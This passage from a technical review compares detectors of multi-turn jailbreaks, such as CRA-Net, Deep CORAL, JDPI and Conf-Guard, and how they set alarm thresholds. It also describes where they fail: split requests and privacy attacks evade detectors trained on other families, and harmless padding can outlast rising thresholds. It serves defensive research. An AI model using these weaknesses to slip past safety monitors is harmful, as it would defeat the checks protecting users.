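On the original benchmark, adding the family term cut the AUROC on split requests from 0.959 to 0.534, close to chance. At a threshold set to catch 90% of attacks in the validation set, the number of benign twins wrongly flagged rose from 1 to 35 out of 120.

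On the paraphrased benchmark, the same change improved the AUROC for every family, and false alarms fell from 51 to 21 of 120. Mishra and colleagues conclude that family-adversarial training makes the encoder's vectors robust to paraphrasing, since the overall AUROC is 0.919 on both versions of the benchmark. The match looks like a coincidence, because they trained a separate network on each version and the two networks' AUROCs differ by 0.2 on split requests.

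On the paraphrased benchmark, the plain network with no adversarial terms (first column of the table) had a slightly higher AUROC than CRA-Net DA in every row, which is a bigger problem for their conclusion. Much of the family term's apparent benefit therefore comes from undoing the damage done by the length term. CRA-Net DA raised fewer false alarms than the plain network, 21 against 29, but the 95% confidence interval for the plain network's rate runs from 0.8% to 61.4%.

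### Why too large a weight removes useful evidence

In the worked update, a weight of 0.8 would have brought the combined gradient to zero. A weight of 1.0 would have made it $-0.1$ and moved the parameter the other way, hiding the attack's family but making attacks harder to detect. A large enough weight removes a feature that marks both an attack and its family.

Hiding the family can also make the remaining features harder to interpret. In the original CRA-Bench, for example, topic drift indicates an attack among split requests but a benign twin among privacy attacks. If drift were the only other feature and the two families were equally common, a detector that could not tell the families apart would do no better than chance.

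This may partly explain the fall on split requests. Mishra and colleagues say the family term suppresses family-specific features, and they describe the loss as a deliberate trade-off. They did not test whether the encoder's vectors still contained information about the family. One could check this by freezing the encoder and training a new family classifier on its output.

Fomin found a similar overlap in single prompts, where the unwanted information was the source dataset. He removed the 16 directions in a language model's activations that best predicted the dataset. Average accuracy on datasets left out of training fell by 1.75 percentage points, while removing 16 random directions made almost no difference. The effect varied widely by dataset, from a gain of 21.4 points to a loss of 34.4. The removed directions evidently carried misleading cues for some datasets and real evidence for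 others.

Fomin also tried gradient reversal and found no setting that both improved accuracy and stayed stable across random seeds. The task is harder with his data than in CRA-Bench because an example's source reveals its label in eleven of the datasets. An encoder that removes information about the dataset must therefore also remove much of the information about the label. For the same reason, family-adversarial training needs benign examples in every family.

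The best weight also depends on the number of families. When Mishra and colleagues expanded the benchmark to five families, they lowered the family weight from 0.3 to 0.1 because 0.3 made the detector clearly worse on families left out of training.

### Matching covariances with Deep CORAL

Sun and Saenko (2016), in *Deep CORAL*, describe a method that needs no second classifier. It compares how the entries of the encoder's vectors vary together in different groups, and penalises any difference. For family $A$ with $n_A$ vectors $z_i$ and mean $\bar z_A$, the covariance matrix is

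$$C_A = \frac{1}{n_A - 1}\sum_{i \in A} (z_i - \bar z_A)(z_i - \bar z_A)^\top.$$

For vectors with $d$ entries, the penalty for families $A$ and $B$ is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{CORAL}} = \frac{1}{4d^2}\,\lVert C_A - C_B \rVert_F^2,$$

where $\lVert \cdot \rVert_F^2$ is the sum of the squared entries. Suppose family $A$ has the two vectors $(0,0)$ and $(2,2)$, and family $B$ has $(0,2)$ and $(2,0)$. Both have the mean $(1,1)$, and each entry varies equally in both families. In $A$, however, the two entries rise together, while in $B$ one rises as the other falls:

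$$C_A = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 2 \\ 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_B = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & -2 \\ -2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad C_A - C_B = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 4 \\ 4 & 0 \end{pmatrix}.$$

The squared entries add up to 32. With $d = 2$, the penalty is $32/16 = 2$. The encoder is trained to minimise the attack loss plus this penalty multiplied by a positive weight.

The penalty would be useless alone because, as Sun and Saenko point out, an encoder could bring it to zero by giving every input the same vector. The attack classifier would then be unable to tell inputs apart. Sun and Saenko weighted the penalty so that it roughly equalled the classification loss by the end of training. In their tests on recognising 31 kinds of object in images from three sources, average accuracy was 72.1% with the penalty and 70.1% without any adaptation.

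Equal covariances don't guarantee that the family is hidden. The formula subtracts each family's mean, so adding 10 to every entry of family $B$'s vectors would leave the penalty unchanged but make the families easy for a classifier to tell apart. A family classifier trained by gradient reversal would detect that difference.

Mishra and colleagues also trained CRA-Net with this penalty in place of the family classifier. On attack families left out of training, the two methods did about equally well after training on four families, and Deep CORAL did better after training on only two. Mishra and colleagues use gradient reversal by default and recommend Deep CORAL when adversarial training is unstable.

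### JDPI: contrastive training and prototypes

Both methods need a family label for every training conversation. Qiu and Li's detector, JDPI (Jailbreak Detection with Prototype Inference), needs only a label of harmful or benign. Qiu and Li train a pretrained sentence encoder on pairs of examples. Two examples with the same label form a positive pair, and a harmful and a benign example form a negative pair.

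The encoder should give every positive pair a higher cosine similarity than every negative pair. For similarities $s_p$ and $s_n$ and a scale $\gamma$, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \log\Big(1 + \sum_{p}\sum_{n} \exp\big[\gamma\,(s_n - s_p)\big]\Big),$$

where $p$ runs over positive pairs and $n$ over negative pairs. Suppose there is one of each and $\gamma = 10$. If the positive pair has a similarity of 0.6 and the negative pair 0.8, the order is wrong and the loss is $\log(1 + e^2) = 2.13$. If training changes the similarities to 0.9 and 0.2, the loss falls to 0.0009.

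This stage pulls all attacks together whatever their family, so it has some of the effect of family-adversarial training without needing family labels. Qiu and Li then add a second stage that pushes different kinds of attack apart. It clusters the harmful examples, treats two from different clusters as a negative pair, and repeats this for up to five rounds. On two other datasets, the second stage made JDPI worse at separating attacks from harmless text. After five rounds, its AUROC fell from 0.986 to 0.961 on the single prompts of WildGuardMix and from 0.877 to 0.833 on the question-answer pairs of BeaverTails.

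To make predictions, JDPI clusters the harmful and benign training vectors separately, with 4 to 12 clusters in each class. The centre of each cluster is a prototype. For a new input, $d_h$ is the cosine distance to the nearest harmful prototype and $d_b$ the distance to the nearest benign one. The score is

$$p = \frac{e^{-d_h/T}}{e^{-d_h/T} + e^{-d_b/T}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(d_b - d_h)/T}},$$

and the detector raises an alarm if $p$ reaches the threshold. A smaller temperature $T$ makes the score more sensitive to the difference in distance. With $T = 0.1$, distances of $d_h = 0.30$ and $d_b = 0.50$ give a score of 0.88.

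### JDPI on conversations

When Qiu and Li replayed cipher conversations turn by turn, JDPI missed fewer attacks and raised fewer false alarms with the full history than with only the latest user turn. The table shows separate results for benign conversations that contain harmful or toxic words. The counts are calculated from the published percentages.

| | Latest user turn only | All user turns so far |
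|---|---|---|
| Missed attacks, of 568 | 36 (6.34%) | 24 (4.23%) |
| False alarms, of 328 benign conversations | 168 (51.22%) | 72 (21.95%) |
| False alarms, of 168 completely benign | 48 (28.57%) | 0 (0%) |
| False alarms, of 160 with harmful words | 120 (75.00%) | 72 (45.00%) |

With the history included, every remaining false alarm came from a benign conversation that contained harmful words. The other 168 benign conversations, which are not ordinary chat, produced no false alarms. That result is still compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1.8% if the conversations are independent.

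These figures come from the encoder after the fifth round of the second stage. After the first stage alone, JDPI flagged every conversation. Over the five rounds, with history included, its false-alarm rate varied between 18.3% and 37.8% without a steady trend. The conventional classifier on the same encoder flagged every conversation at most checkpoints, but after the fourth round it beat JDPI, with 30.5% false alarms and 1.9% misses against JDPI's 37.8% and 4.2%. The thresholds changed between checkpoints, which may explain much of this variation. The replay is good evidence that history helps JDPI, but weak evidence that prototypes are better than a classifier.

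It also doesn't test an unseen attack type, because both the training and the test attacks are ciphers. Qiu and Li come closer in a second experiment, training on one of four datasets and testing on another, in all 12 combinations. On average, JDPI had a false alarm rate of 32.6% and a miss rate of 26.1%, compared with 47.3% and 16.7% for the classifier. Their average AUROCs were nearly equal, at 0.769 and 0.764, so JDPI had fewer false alarms mainly by missing more attacks. On complete cipher prompts, JDPI had an AUROC of 0.964 after training on ciphers but only 0.831 after training on WildGuardMix.

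### Training on more families and hard negatives

A simpler approach is to keep the loss unchanged and train on more varied data. Hu and colleagues trained their two-level encoder with ordinary cross-entropy on eight attack strategies and synthetic hard negatives. A feature that marks only one attack family can't identify attacks from the others, so the encoder has to learn other features too. In Mishra and colleagues' tests, increasing the number of training families from two to four improved results on left-out families far more than adding gradient reversal or Deep CORAL did.

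Hard negatives weaken misleading features directly. Suppose 900 of the 1,000 attacks in a training set escalate gradually, as do 100 of its 1,000 benign conversations. An escalating conversation is then an attack nine times out of ten. Adding 800 benign conversations that escalate makes the odds even, so escalation alone no longer justifies an alarm. A conversation that does not escalate is still probably benign, so the feature keeps some influence. The new conversations must also resemble the attacks in other ways, or the encoder will learn whatever difference remains.

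Training on more attack families may matter less for single prompts. *AttentionSwitch* (2026) describes a defence that selects and rescales some of a chatbot's attention heads so that the chatbot rejects attacks. The defence rejected 96.58% of attacks on average when trained on three groups of harmful examples (plain requests, jailbreaks written by people and jailbreaks generated by optimisation). It rejected 96.44% when trained on plain harmful requests alone, and refused harmless requests at about the same rate.

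A likely reason is that a single-prompt jailbreak usually still contains the harmful request, so a defence can recognise it and ignore the text around it. When a request is split into acceptable questions, none of them contains the harmful request, so this result probably doesn't carry over to the multi-turn attacks that are hardest to detect.

### What each method assumes about a new attack

Ganin and Lempitsky had unlabeled examples of the images on which they wanted their classifier to work. They cite a bound on the error there:

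$$\text{error}_{\text{new}} \le \text{error}_{\text{known}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\,D + C.$$

The distance $D$ measures how well a classifier can tell the new vectors from the known ones, and gradient reversal reduces $D$. The constant $C$ is small only if a single classifier could do well on both sets of vectors. In the drift example, the two families need opposite rules based on drift, so $C$ stays large however well the vectors match.

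Family-adversarial training can reduce the distance between known attack families, but it can't reduce or measure the distance to a family nobody has tried yet, because developers have no examples of it. Using unlabeled live conversations as the new data would be risky. If half of the training conversations are attacks and almost none of the live ones are, making the two sets of vectors indistinguishable would push about half of the live conversations into the region that training attacks occupy. This could cause many false alarms.

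Another option is to train the detector to recognise normal inputs. *Learning to Detect Unknown Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (Liang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) does this for single prompts that combine text and images. Simple classifiers, trained on plain safe and unsafe prompts without any jailbreaks, estimate how unsafe an input appears at each layer of the chatbot. A separate network learns to compress and reconstruct these estimates, using safe inputs only. The detector raises an alarm if the network reconstructs a new input's estimates badly.

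The AUROC was at least 0.9997 for each of three chatbots on five kinds of attack that were absent from training. But the "safe" training examples were questions about images, such as whether a vehicle is tall. These are far more uniform than ordinary chat, because people use chatbots for so many things that a harmless conversation can easily be unusual.

| Method | What it assumes about a new attack | Where the assumption can fail |
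|---|---|---|
| Family-adversarial training | It shares a feature with known attacks that does not reveal their family | Its only warning signs are ones the encoder has discarded |
| Deep CORAL | As above, and matching covariances is enough to expose that feature | Families still differ in their means or in other ways |
| JDPI | Its vector lies closer to a known harmful prototype than to any benign one | It is far from both, and a small difference settles the score |
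| Learning what is safe | It looks unlike safe conversations | It imitates an everyday conversation closely |
| More families and hard negatives | It resembles a training family or combines features of several | It works in a way that no training family does |

JDPI's score depends only on the difference between two distances, so an input at distances of 0.90 and 1.10 gets the same score (0.88) as one at 0.30 and 0.50. The detector therefore gives a confident answer even when the input resembles nothing in its training data.

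All the methods except learning what is safe rely on new attacks resembling old ones to some degree. In *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks* (2025), a BERT classifier was tested on types of single-prompt jailbreak that were missing from its training data. Its AUROC stayed very high, but its miss rate rose to 8%. The paper concludes that the more distinct a jailbreak's strategy is, the less likely the classifier is to detect it.

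## How well do they recognise unseen attack types?

A detector can handle one kind of new attack and fail on another. Mishra and colleagues trained CRA-Net only on synthetic conversations, and it scored attacks from another source higher than ordinary chats in about 92% of pairs. When they left a whole attack family out of training, the network often scored that family's attacks lower than their benign counterparts.

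An attack can be new to a detector in its wording, its author, the dataset it comes from or the way it works.

| Test | What changes | What can stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| New wording | The sentences | The plan of the attack, its topic and its source |
| New authors | Who or what wrote the attacks | The attack family |
| New dataset | Topics, format and style, often for both classes | The attack family |
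| New attack family | How the attack works | The generator, the topics and the format |

A detector that does well on one of these tests won't necessarily do well on the others. For example, it may recognise a role-play opening in any wording and from any author, but have no way to recognise a harmful request split into harmless questions.

### New wording

Researchers can test a detector on new wording by training it on one set of sentences and running it on rewritten versions. Mishra and colleagues came close to this with their paraphrased benchmark. CRA-Net's AUROC fell from 0.993 to 0.829 on that benchmark, while the family-adversarial version stayed at 0.919.

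They treat such a fall as a measure of how much a detector had relied on memorised templates. Memorisation can't be the whole explanation, because topic drift, which involves no training, also changed, from 0.553 to 0.616. Paraphrasing evidently made some conversations easier or harder to classify even without memorisation. The fall of 0.164 is much larger than the change in topic drift, so memorisation is still a plausible cause of most of it.

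The steady 0.919 comes from two separately trained networks. The second had already trained on almost every sentence pattern in its test set, with different names and topics filled in. In gradual pressure and privacy attacks, each position in the conversation has its own template with nine versions. About 120 of the 200 attacks in each family went into the training set, so each version appears there about 13 times on average.

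Mishra and colleagues also describe a stricter test, in which they disguise the test attacks after training by paraphrasing them, inserting harmless turns or varying how the assistant's replies refer to people and places. The paper gives no results for this test.

### New authors

Mishra and colleagues assembled a test set, Human-CRA-Transfer, to find out whether CRA-Net could recognise attacks by other authors. It contains 750 gradual escalations from CoSafe, which they describe as human-written, and 222 ordinary ShareGPT chats. Every conversation has three user turns. CRA-Net was trained only on the paraphrased benchmark, and neither guard model was trained on it.

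| Detector | AUROC | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple network on each input's highest value | 0.491 | Not given |
| CRA-Net, length term only | 0.919 | 0.890 to 0.943 |
| CRA-Net, length and family terms | 0.929 | 0.903 to 0.953 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 0.695 | 0.643 to 0.741 |
| Qwen3Guard, 0.6 billion parameters | 0.997 | 0.989 to 1.000 |

The family term made little difference here. The two CRA-Net versions differ by 0.010, and their intervals overlap almost completely. Since both scored the same conversations, an interval for the difference would compare them more precisely, but Mishra and colleagues don't report one.

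CRA-Net and the simple network performed almost equally well on the paraphrased benchmark, but on this test CRA-Net did better, and the simple network did no better than chance. This is some evidence that following the signals over time helps with unfamiliar attacks.

CRA-Net's threshold transferred much less well than its ranking. Mishra and colleagues had set it to catch 90% of attacks in the synthetic validation set. On the new conversations, the version with only the length term caught 20.7% of the attacks (about 155 of 750) and flagged 1.8% of the chats (4 of 222). To catch 90%, it would have needed a threshold that flagged 16.2% of the chats. Conversation length may be part of the reason. CRA-Net was trained only on eight-exchange conversations, and the loss gave the last exchanges the most weight, so its score may still have been low when a three-exchange attack ended.

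The AUROC of 0.919 may also overstate how well the network detects attacks, because the attacks and the chats come from different collections. The network trained on neither, but a cue it learned from its synthetic training data, such as reply length, could still happen to separate them. A fairer test would take benign conversations from the same source as the attacks.

Llama Guard was almost perfect on the synthetic benchmark, so its 0.695 here shows how little a synthetic result can predict. Qwen3Guard did well on both, but CoSafe was published before Qwen3Guard came out, so Qwen3Guard's training data may have included similar attacks. Mishra and colleagues also list a 100% false-alarm rate for Qwen3Guard at 90% detection, which must be a mistake. A detector that had to flag every chat to catch 90% of the attacks would have an AUROC of at most 0.9.

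### New dataset

Fomin measured how much worse a detector performs on an unfamiliar dataset, using single prompts rather than conversations. The detector is a linear probe on a language model's activations at the end of the user's message. Fomin started with 18 datasets and merged the smallest into a similar one, leaving 17. In ordinary cross-validation, every dataset supplies both training and test prompts. In the stricter test, Fomin trained the probe on 16 datasets and tested it on the remaining one, repeating this for each dataset.

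| Language model | AUROC, cross-validation | AUROC, held-out datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

All four probes were nearly perfect in cross-validation, but their AUROC fell by between 0.08 and 0.17 on unseen attack types. A conventional test set would not have revealed this drop. On new prompts from datasets that were also in the training set, the Llama probe had an AUROC of 0.997.

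Part of the drop may come from pooling the scores of 17 separately trained probes to calculate the held-out AUROC. A score of 0.6 from one probe may mean the same as 0.8 from another, and such differences lower the pooled AUROC even if each probe ranks its own test prompts well. They would also matter in practice, because a service normally keeps one threshold when its traffic changes. At a fixed threshold of 0.5, accuracy on one dataset was 94.5% when the probe had trained on other prompts from that dataset and 69.1% when it had not. On another dataset, accuracy fell by only 1.2 percentage points.

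Results can differ widely between similar datasets. AdvBench and HarmBench both consist mainly of harmful requests without a jailbreak around them, but when Fomin held out each dataset in turn, the Llama probe caught 90.8% of the AdvBench prompts and only 42.8% of the HarmBench ones. The choice of language model can matter even more. On a held-out set of attacks hidden in the output of software tools, the Llama probe caught 98.9% and the smallest Qwen probe caught none.

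Benign datasets can be unfamiliar too. The Llama probe flagged 0.4% of the prompts in Dolly, a collection of ordinary instructions, when Dolly was left out of training. The rate was 17.4% for a collection of emails from the company Enron.

Gradient reversal raised average accuracy on held-out datasets by only 0.4 percentage points, and none of the seven remedies Fomin tried raised it by more than 0.7.

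Jeon and colleagues ran a test that includes multi-turn attacks, with prompts from two benchmarks that they kept out of training. However, they used the same four attack techniques in training and testing, and two of the four chat models in the test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had also written replies for the training set. Their encoders' miss rates therefore apply to new requests in familiar kinds of attack. Hu and colleagues' test has a similar limit.

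### New attack family

Mishra and colleagues first ran a leave-one-family-out test with the original wording of their benchmark. They trained CRA-Net on two attack families and used it to score all 400 conversations from the third. With only the length term, its AUROC was 1.000 on gradual pressure, 0.447 on split requests and 0.000 on privacy attacks, where every benign twin scored higher than every attack.

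Topic drift could produce this result. It runs in the opposite direction in privacy attacks, so a network that applied the rule it had learned from the other two families would get every pair wrong. But Mishra and colleagues again attribute the result to the names in the twins. With a threshold set on the training families, the network flagged all 200 benign twins of the privacy attacks, and all 200 twins of the split requests when that family was left out of training.

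The perfect score on gradual pressure is weak evidence of a general skill. Mishra and colleagues attribute it to declining refusal, which doesn't depend on particular templates. But drift alone also separates gradual-pressure attacks perfectly, so they are easy to detect.

They repeated the test on the paraphrased benchmark and on a larger version with two more families. In one new family, the user sets up a persona before making the request, and in the other, the user buries the request among long harmless messages. The table gives the AUROC on each family when it was left out.

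| Training | Split requests | Gradual pressure | Privacy attacks | Persona | Buried request | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two families, length term only | 0.161 | 0.914 | 0.076 | – | – | 0.384 |
| Two families, length and family terms | 0.167 | 0.477 | 0.133 | – | – | 0.259 |
| Two families, length term and Deep CORAL | 0.169 | 0.936 | 0.048 | – | – | 0.385 |
| Four families, length term only | 0.339 | 1.000 | 0.418 | 0.745 | 0.636 | 0.628 |
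| Four families, length and family terms | 0.259 | 1.000 | 0.511 | 0.705 | 0.762 | 0.647 |
| Four families, length term and Deep CORAL | 0.462 | 0.927 | 0.340 | 0.984 | 0.461 | 0.635 |

All three methods scored below chance on split requests, even after training on four other attack families. On privacy attacks, two methods scored below chance and the third barely above it. Deep CORAL also scored below chance on buried requests. A mean of about 0.63 hides these failures because it averages them with the near-perfect scores on gradual pressure.

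The drop in AUROC from leaving an attack family out of training varies a lot between families. When CRA-Net with the length term trained on all five families, its AUROC was 0.905 on split requests and 0.864 on persona attacks. When the family being tested was left out of training, its AUROC fell to 0.339 on split requests and 0.745 on persona attacks.

Topic drift alone, which needs no training, had a higher mean AUROC than any of the trained networks had on missing families. On the five paraphrased families, the highest drift at any exchange had AUROCs of 0.999, 0.963, 0.204, 0.653 and 0.792, in the order of the table, with a mean of 0.722. Mishra and colleagues measured drift on a smaller set of test conversations, so the figures aren't exactly comparable. But when CRA-Net was trained on the other families, it was worse at recognising split requests than drift, which is one of its own inputs,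 and that difference is far too large for the smaller test set to matter.

Adding training families helped. The means for two and four training families cover different sets of missing families, so a fairer comparison uses only the three families that appear in both sets. On those three, going from two to four training families raised the mean from 0.384 to 0.586 with the length term only, from 0.259 to 0.590 with the family term, and from 0.385 to 0.576 with Deep CORAL. Four families also supply twice as many training conversations as two, and Mishra and colleagues didn't test whether more conversations from the same two families would have helped as much.

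There is little sign that the family term itself helps. With four training families, it raised the mean by 0.019, and even that gain may be due to how the researchers set its weight. The earlier weight of 0.3 gave a mean of 0.465 on missing families, so they appear to have chosen 0.1 by its score on the families that were supposed to be unseen. A developer facing a new attack can't choose the weight this way. A sound procedure would choose it by training on three of the four training families and checking the fourth, then use the missing family once, at the end. With two training families the weight was 0.5, so the large improvement from two families to four also reflects a change of weight.

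For two training families, Mishra and colleagues report a family-adversarial mean of 0.387 in their text but 0.259 in their table. The higher figure would put the method level with the others, but the table is almost certainly right, because 0.259 is the average of the three scores listed beside it.

They conclude that CRA-Net is a detector for attack families it has trained on, and they don't recommend it as a general defence against new ones.

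### Why some families transfer and others don't

Sheta and colleagues' gradient score varies just as much between kinds of attack, although it was never trained on conversations. They compared every attack with the same 2,000 WildChat conversations, so differences in AUROC must come from the attacks. They scored each conversation by its highest-scoring user turn, and the AUROC was 0.81 on the human-written MHJ attacks and 0.50 on successful Crescendo attacks. Within MHJ, it ranged from 0.76 for direct requests to 0.90 for injected instructions, though there were only 32 injected-instruction attacks.

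A program wrote the Crescendo attacks, and they all rely on gradual escalation. They differ from MHJ in both respects, so the comparison can't separate the effect of program authorship from that of the attack family. Testing the same detector on Crescendo-style escalations written by people and by a program would separate the two effects.

A detector can also perform nearly perfectly on an attack family left out of its training. *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks* (2026) describes AdvGuard, which detects attempts to make a chatbot reveal its system prompt, the hidden instructions from its developer. Trained on three of four attack families at a time, AdvGuard caught an average of 99.98% of the attacks in the fourth and flagged none of the roughly 1,000 benign prompts in each test.

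Detecting attempts to obtain the system prompt is a much narrower task than detecting multi-turn jailbreaks. All four attack families have this same goal, so a detector that recognises it can succeed whatever the method. Multi-turn jailbreaks have many goals, and when a request is split across turns, no single turn has to reveal the goal. The benign prompts in the training and test sets also came from one pool.

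Fomin's results fit this explanation, at least for single prompts. Fomin left whole categories of attack out of training, as well as single datasets. When both AdvBench and HarmBench were left out, the Llama probe's accuracy on their plain harmful requests fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Each dataset had evidently helped the probe recognise the other, because the two contain similar requests. Leaving out the jailbreak category lowered accuracy on jailbreaks only from 70.8% to 69.8%, but two of the mixed datasets that remained in training also contain jailbreaks, so this wasn't a test on an unseen attack type.

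### Better coverage of one family can weaken another

*Beyond AUROC* (Tehabsim, Al-Housani and colleagues, 2026) tested four detectors on twelve families of single-prompt jailbreak. All four used a chat model's internal signals, and one was a linear probe trained on 800 harmful and 800 benign prompts. The harmful prompts came from collections of harmful requests and included none of the test attacks.

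Tehabsim and colleagues found that detectors could have a high AUROC on an attack family yet catch only a small share of its attacks. This can happen when a service tolerates very few false alarms. Suppose every attack in a family scores higher than 95% of benign prompts but lower than the other 5%. The AUROC is 0.95, yet a threshold that allows 1% false alarms catches none of the attacks. An average over families can hide a low detection rate in one of them, so they recommend reporting the detection rate for each family at a stated false-alarm rate.

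They also changed the examples that a detector uses for comparison. One of the four detectors, MTK, keeps 800 benign and 800 harmful reference prompts. At each layer of the chat model, it finds the $k$ benign references nearest to a new prompt. For the $j$-th nearest, it counts the harmful references that are nearer still, $m_j$, and computes

$$r = \frac{k+1}{2} + \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} m_j.$$

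With $k = 3$ and counts of 0, 1 and 4, $r = 2 + 5/3 = 3.67$. If no harmful reference were nearer than any of the three, $r$ would be 2. A higher value means harmful references are closer to the new prompt.

Tehabsim and colleagues replaced some of the harmful references with examples of one attack type, kept the total the same, and reset the threshold. These changes substantially altered which attack families the detector caught, and detection of one family could improve while detection of others got worse. This is probably because the number of references was fixed, so each example added for one family replaced one that may have been close to attacks from another. Encoders don't keep a list of references, so they may not have the same trade-off, but a developer who retrains one on a new attack should still check the detection rates for the old families.

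A family's size can also be misleading. In one of the twelve families, the published prompts contained the same request and differed mainly in the string of characters added to the end, so a detector could catch the whole family by recognising that request. Tehabsim and colleagues therefore built a version that used the same kind of attack with 850 different requests.

Even a formal guarantee doesn't extend to a new family of attacks. Zhang and colleagues' Conf-Guard lets a developer choose a detection rate, such as 90%, and uses a set of known attacks to find a threshold that achieves it. The proof assumes that the new attack and the known ones are exchangeable, meaning that shuffling their order would leave their joint probabilities unchanged. They suggest hiring attackers at random from a fixed pool, which would satisfy this assumption for later attacks by people from the same pool, but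 not for attacks by an outsider who invents a new method.

The guarantee is also an average over the attacks it covers. If ten attack families are equally common, a detector can reach 90% by catching every attack in nine of them and none in the tenth.

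## How is the alarm threshold chosen?

AUROC measures only how well a detector ranks conversations, but a live service has to use a single threshold. The developer can choose it by fixing either the detection rate on known attacks or the false-alarm rate on benign conversations.

### Fixing detection or fixing false alarms

Suppose a detector gives these scores to ten attacks and twenty benign conversations:

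- Attacks: 0.95, 0.91, 0.88, 0.84, 0.80, 0.74, 0.66, 0.58, 0.45, 0.30
- Benign: 0.70, 0.52, 0.48, 0.40, 0.35, and fifteen scores below 0.30

The attack scores higher in 190 of the 200 possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.95. The two rules give different thresholds:

| Rule | Threshold | Attacks caught | Benign conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catch 90% of attacks | 0.44 | 9 of 10 | 3 of 20 (15%) |
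| Flag 5% of benign conversations | 0.55 | 8 of 10 | 1 of 20 (5%) |

Each rule controls only one kind of error. If every benign score rose by 0.1, the first rule's threshold would stay at 0.44, and the false-alarm rate would increase from 15% to 25%. The second rule's threshold would not change if attackers found a method that scored 0.30 every time. Mishra and colleagues used the first rule for CRA-Net, so their procedure did not limit its false alarms on ShareGPT.

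### When attacks are rare

In testing, Hu and colleagues' two-level encoder detected 92.1% of attacks and raised false alarms on 2.8% of ordinary conversations. If a service had 100,000 conversations and 100 were attacks, those rates would produce about 92 true alarms and 2,797 false ones, so only about 3% of the alarms would be correct. In the test, 95.9% of alarms were correct because 41.7% of the conversations were attacks.

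For an attack rate $\pi$, a detection rate $d$ and a false-alarm rate $f$, the share of alarms that are correct is

$$\frac{\pi d}{\pi d + (1-\pi) f}.$$

For half the alarms to be correct in this example, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 2.8% to 0.092%. Attacks may be even rarer than the example assumes. Mishra and colleagues found 59 flagged escalations in 200,000 WildChat conversations, or about 30 per 100,000, although the moderation filter they used probably missed some. If attacks were that rare and the false-alarm rate stayed at 2.8%, only 1% of the alarms would be correct.

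Because attacks are rare, 0.5 is also a poor default threshold. Suppose the score is an accurate probability for data like the training set, where about half the conversations are attacks. A score of 0.5 then means the evidence fits an attack and a harmless conversation equally well. If only one conversation in 1,000 is an attack, the odds are about 999 to 1 that a conversation scoring 0.5 is harmless, and the score would have to reach 0.999 for an attack to be as likely as not.

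### Checking after every turn

These calculations assume one decision per conversation. False alarms build up when a service checks after every turn. If the chance of a false alarm is 0.5% per turn and the errors are independent, the chance of at least one in 20 turns is

$$1 - 0.995^{20} = 9.5\%.$$

Errors within a conversation are rarely independent, because a detector that rereads the history gets mostly the same input at turn 12 as at turn 11. Whatever the correlation, the share of conversations with a false alarm must be between 0.5%, if the same conversations trigger the false alarms at every turn, and 10%, if no conversation triggers more than one.

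Suppose 1% of users discuss a sensitive subject and have a 50% chance of a false alarm at each turn, while nobody else gets one. The average false alarm rate is still 0.5% per turn, but only about 1% of conversations get a false alarm within 20 turns. That is much better than 9.5%, but the detector is almost certain to flag each of those users.

A developer can avoid estimating the correlation by calibrating on whole conversations. Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, count a safe conversation as a false alarm if its score crosses the threshold at any step. With $n$ safe conversations and a target rate $\varepsilon$, their basic rule picks the most sensitive threshold at which the number of false alarms, $k$, satisfies

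$$\frac{k+1}{n+1} \le \varepsilon.$$

With 1,000 safe conversations and a target false-alarm rate of 1%, the rule allows nine false alarms. This keeps the rate below 1% on average over the samples a developer might have drawn, but an unlucky sample can still give a threshold that exceeds the target. A second rule keeps the rate below the target for all but a chosen fraction of samples. If that fraction is 5%, the second rule allows only three false alarms.

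Schirmer and colleagues tested both rules on multi-turn conversations in which people had tried to make a chatbot misbehave, with Llama Guard scoring each conversation so far. False alarms stayed within the target, but Llama Guard caught less than 80% of the unsafe conversations. Calibration only sets a cutoff in the existing ranking of conversations. *ConformalGuard* (2026), which describes a phishing detector, not Conf-Guard, makes the same point.

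A single threshold can meet an overall false-alarm target while flagging harmless long conversations much more often than short ones. If each turn has an independent 0.2% chance of a false alarm, the false-alarm rate is 1.0% for five-turn conversations and 7.7% for 40-turn ones. If nine in ten conversations have five turns and the rest have 40, the overall rate is only 1.7%. Schirmer and colleagues suggest a separate threshold for each step as future work. Raising the threshold as a conversation goes on would reduce false alarms in long conversations, but an attacker could chat harmlessly until the threshold was high enough to avoid detection.

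A long conversation can also lower a score. Sheta and colleagues recommend length-aware thresholds because harmless turns dilute their gradient score when it covers the whole history. In conversations with at least seven user turns, the score's AUROC was 0.74 on the full history and 0.86 on single turns. The right correction for length therefore depends on how the detector combines turns.

### How many benign conversations are enough?

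CRA-Net's family-adversarial version raised no false alarms on about 1,000 ShareGPT conversations, but its actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 0.3% at 95% confidence. If the actual rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no false alarms in 1,000 independent benign conversations is $(1-p)^{1000}$, which falls to 5% when $p$ is about 0.3%. In the example with 100,000 conversations, a 0.3% rate would mean about 300 false alarms and 92 true ones.

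To show that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1%, a developer needs about 3,000 benign conversations with no false alarms. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) points out that such minimum sample sizes are older than language-model monitoring. They come from Neyman-Pearson classification, which limits one error rate and then minimizes the other.

Sampling error also affects the threshold. A developer who wants a 1% false-alarm rate and has 200 benign conversations must set the threshold from only the two or three highest scores, so one unusual conversation can move it a long way.

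### How Conf-Guard guarantees a detection rate

Zhang and colleagues' Conf-Guard fixes the detection rate and adds a formal guarantee. It computes a risk score after each exchange and ends the conversation when the score reaches a threshold $\hat\lambda$, before the user sees the latest reply. (Zhang and colleagues write the score with the opposite sign, so theirs falls as risk rises.)

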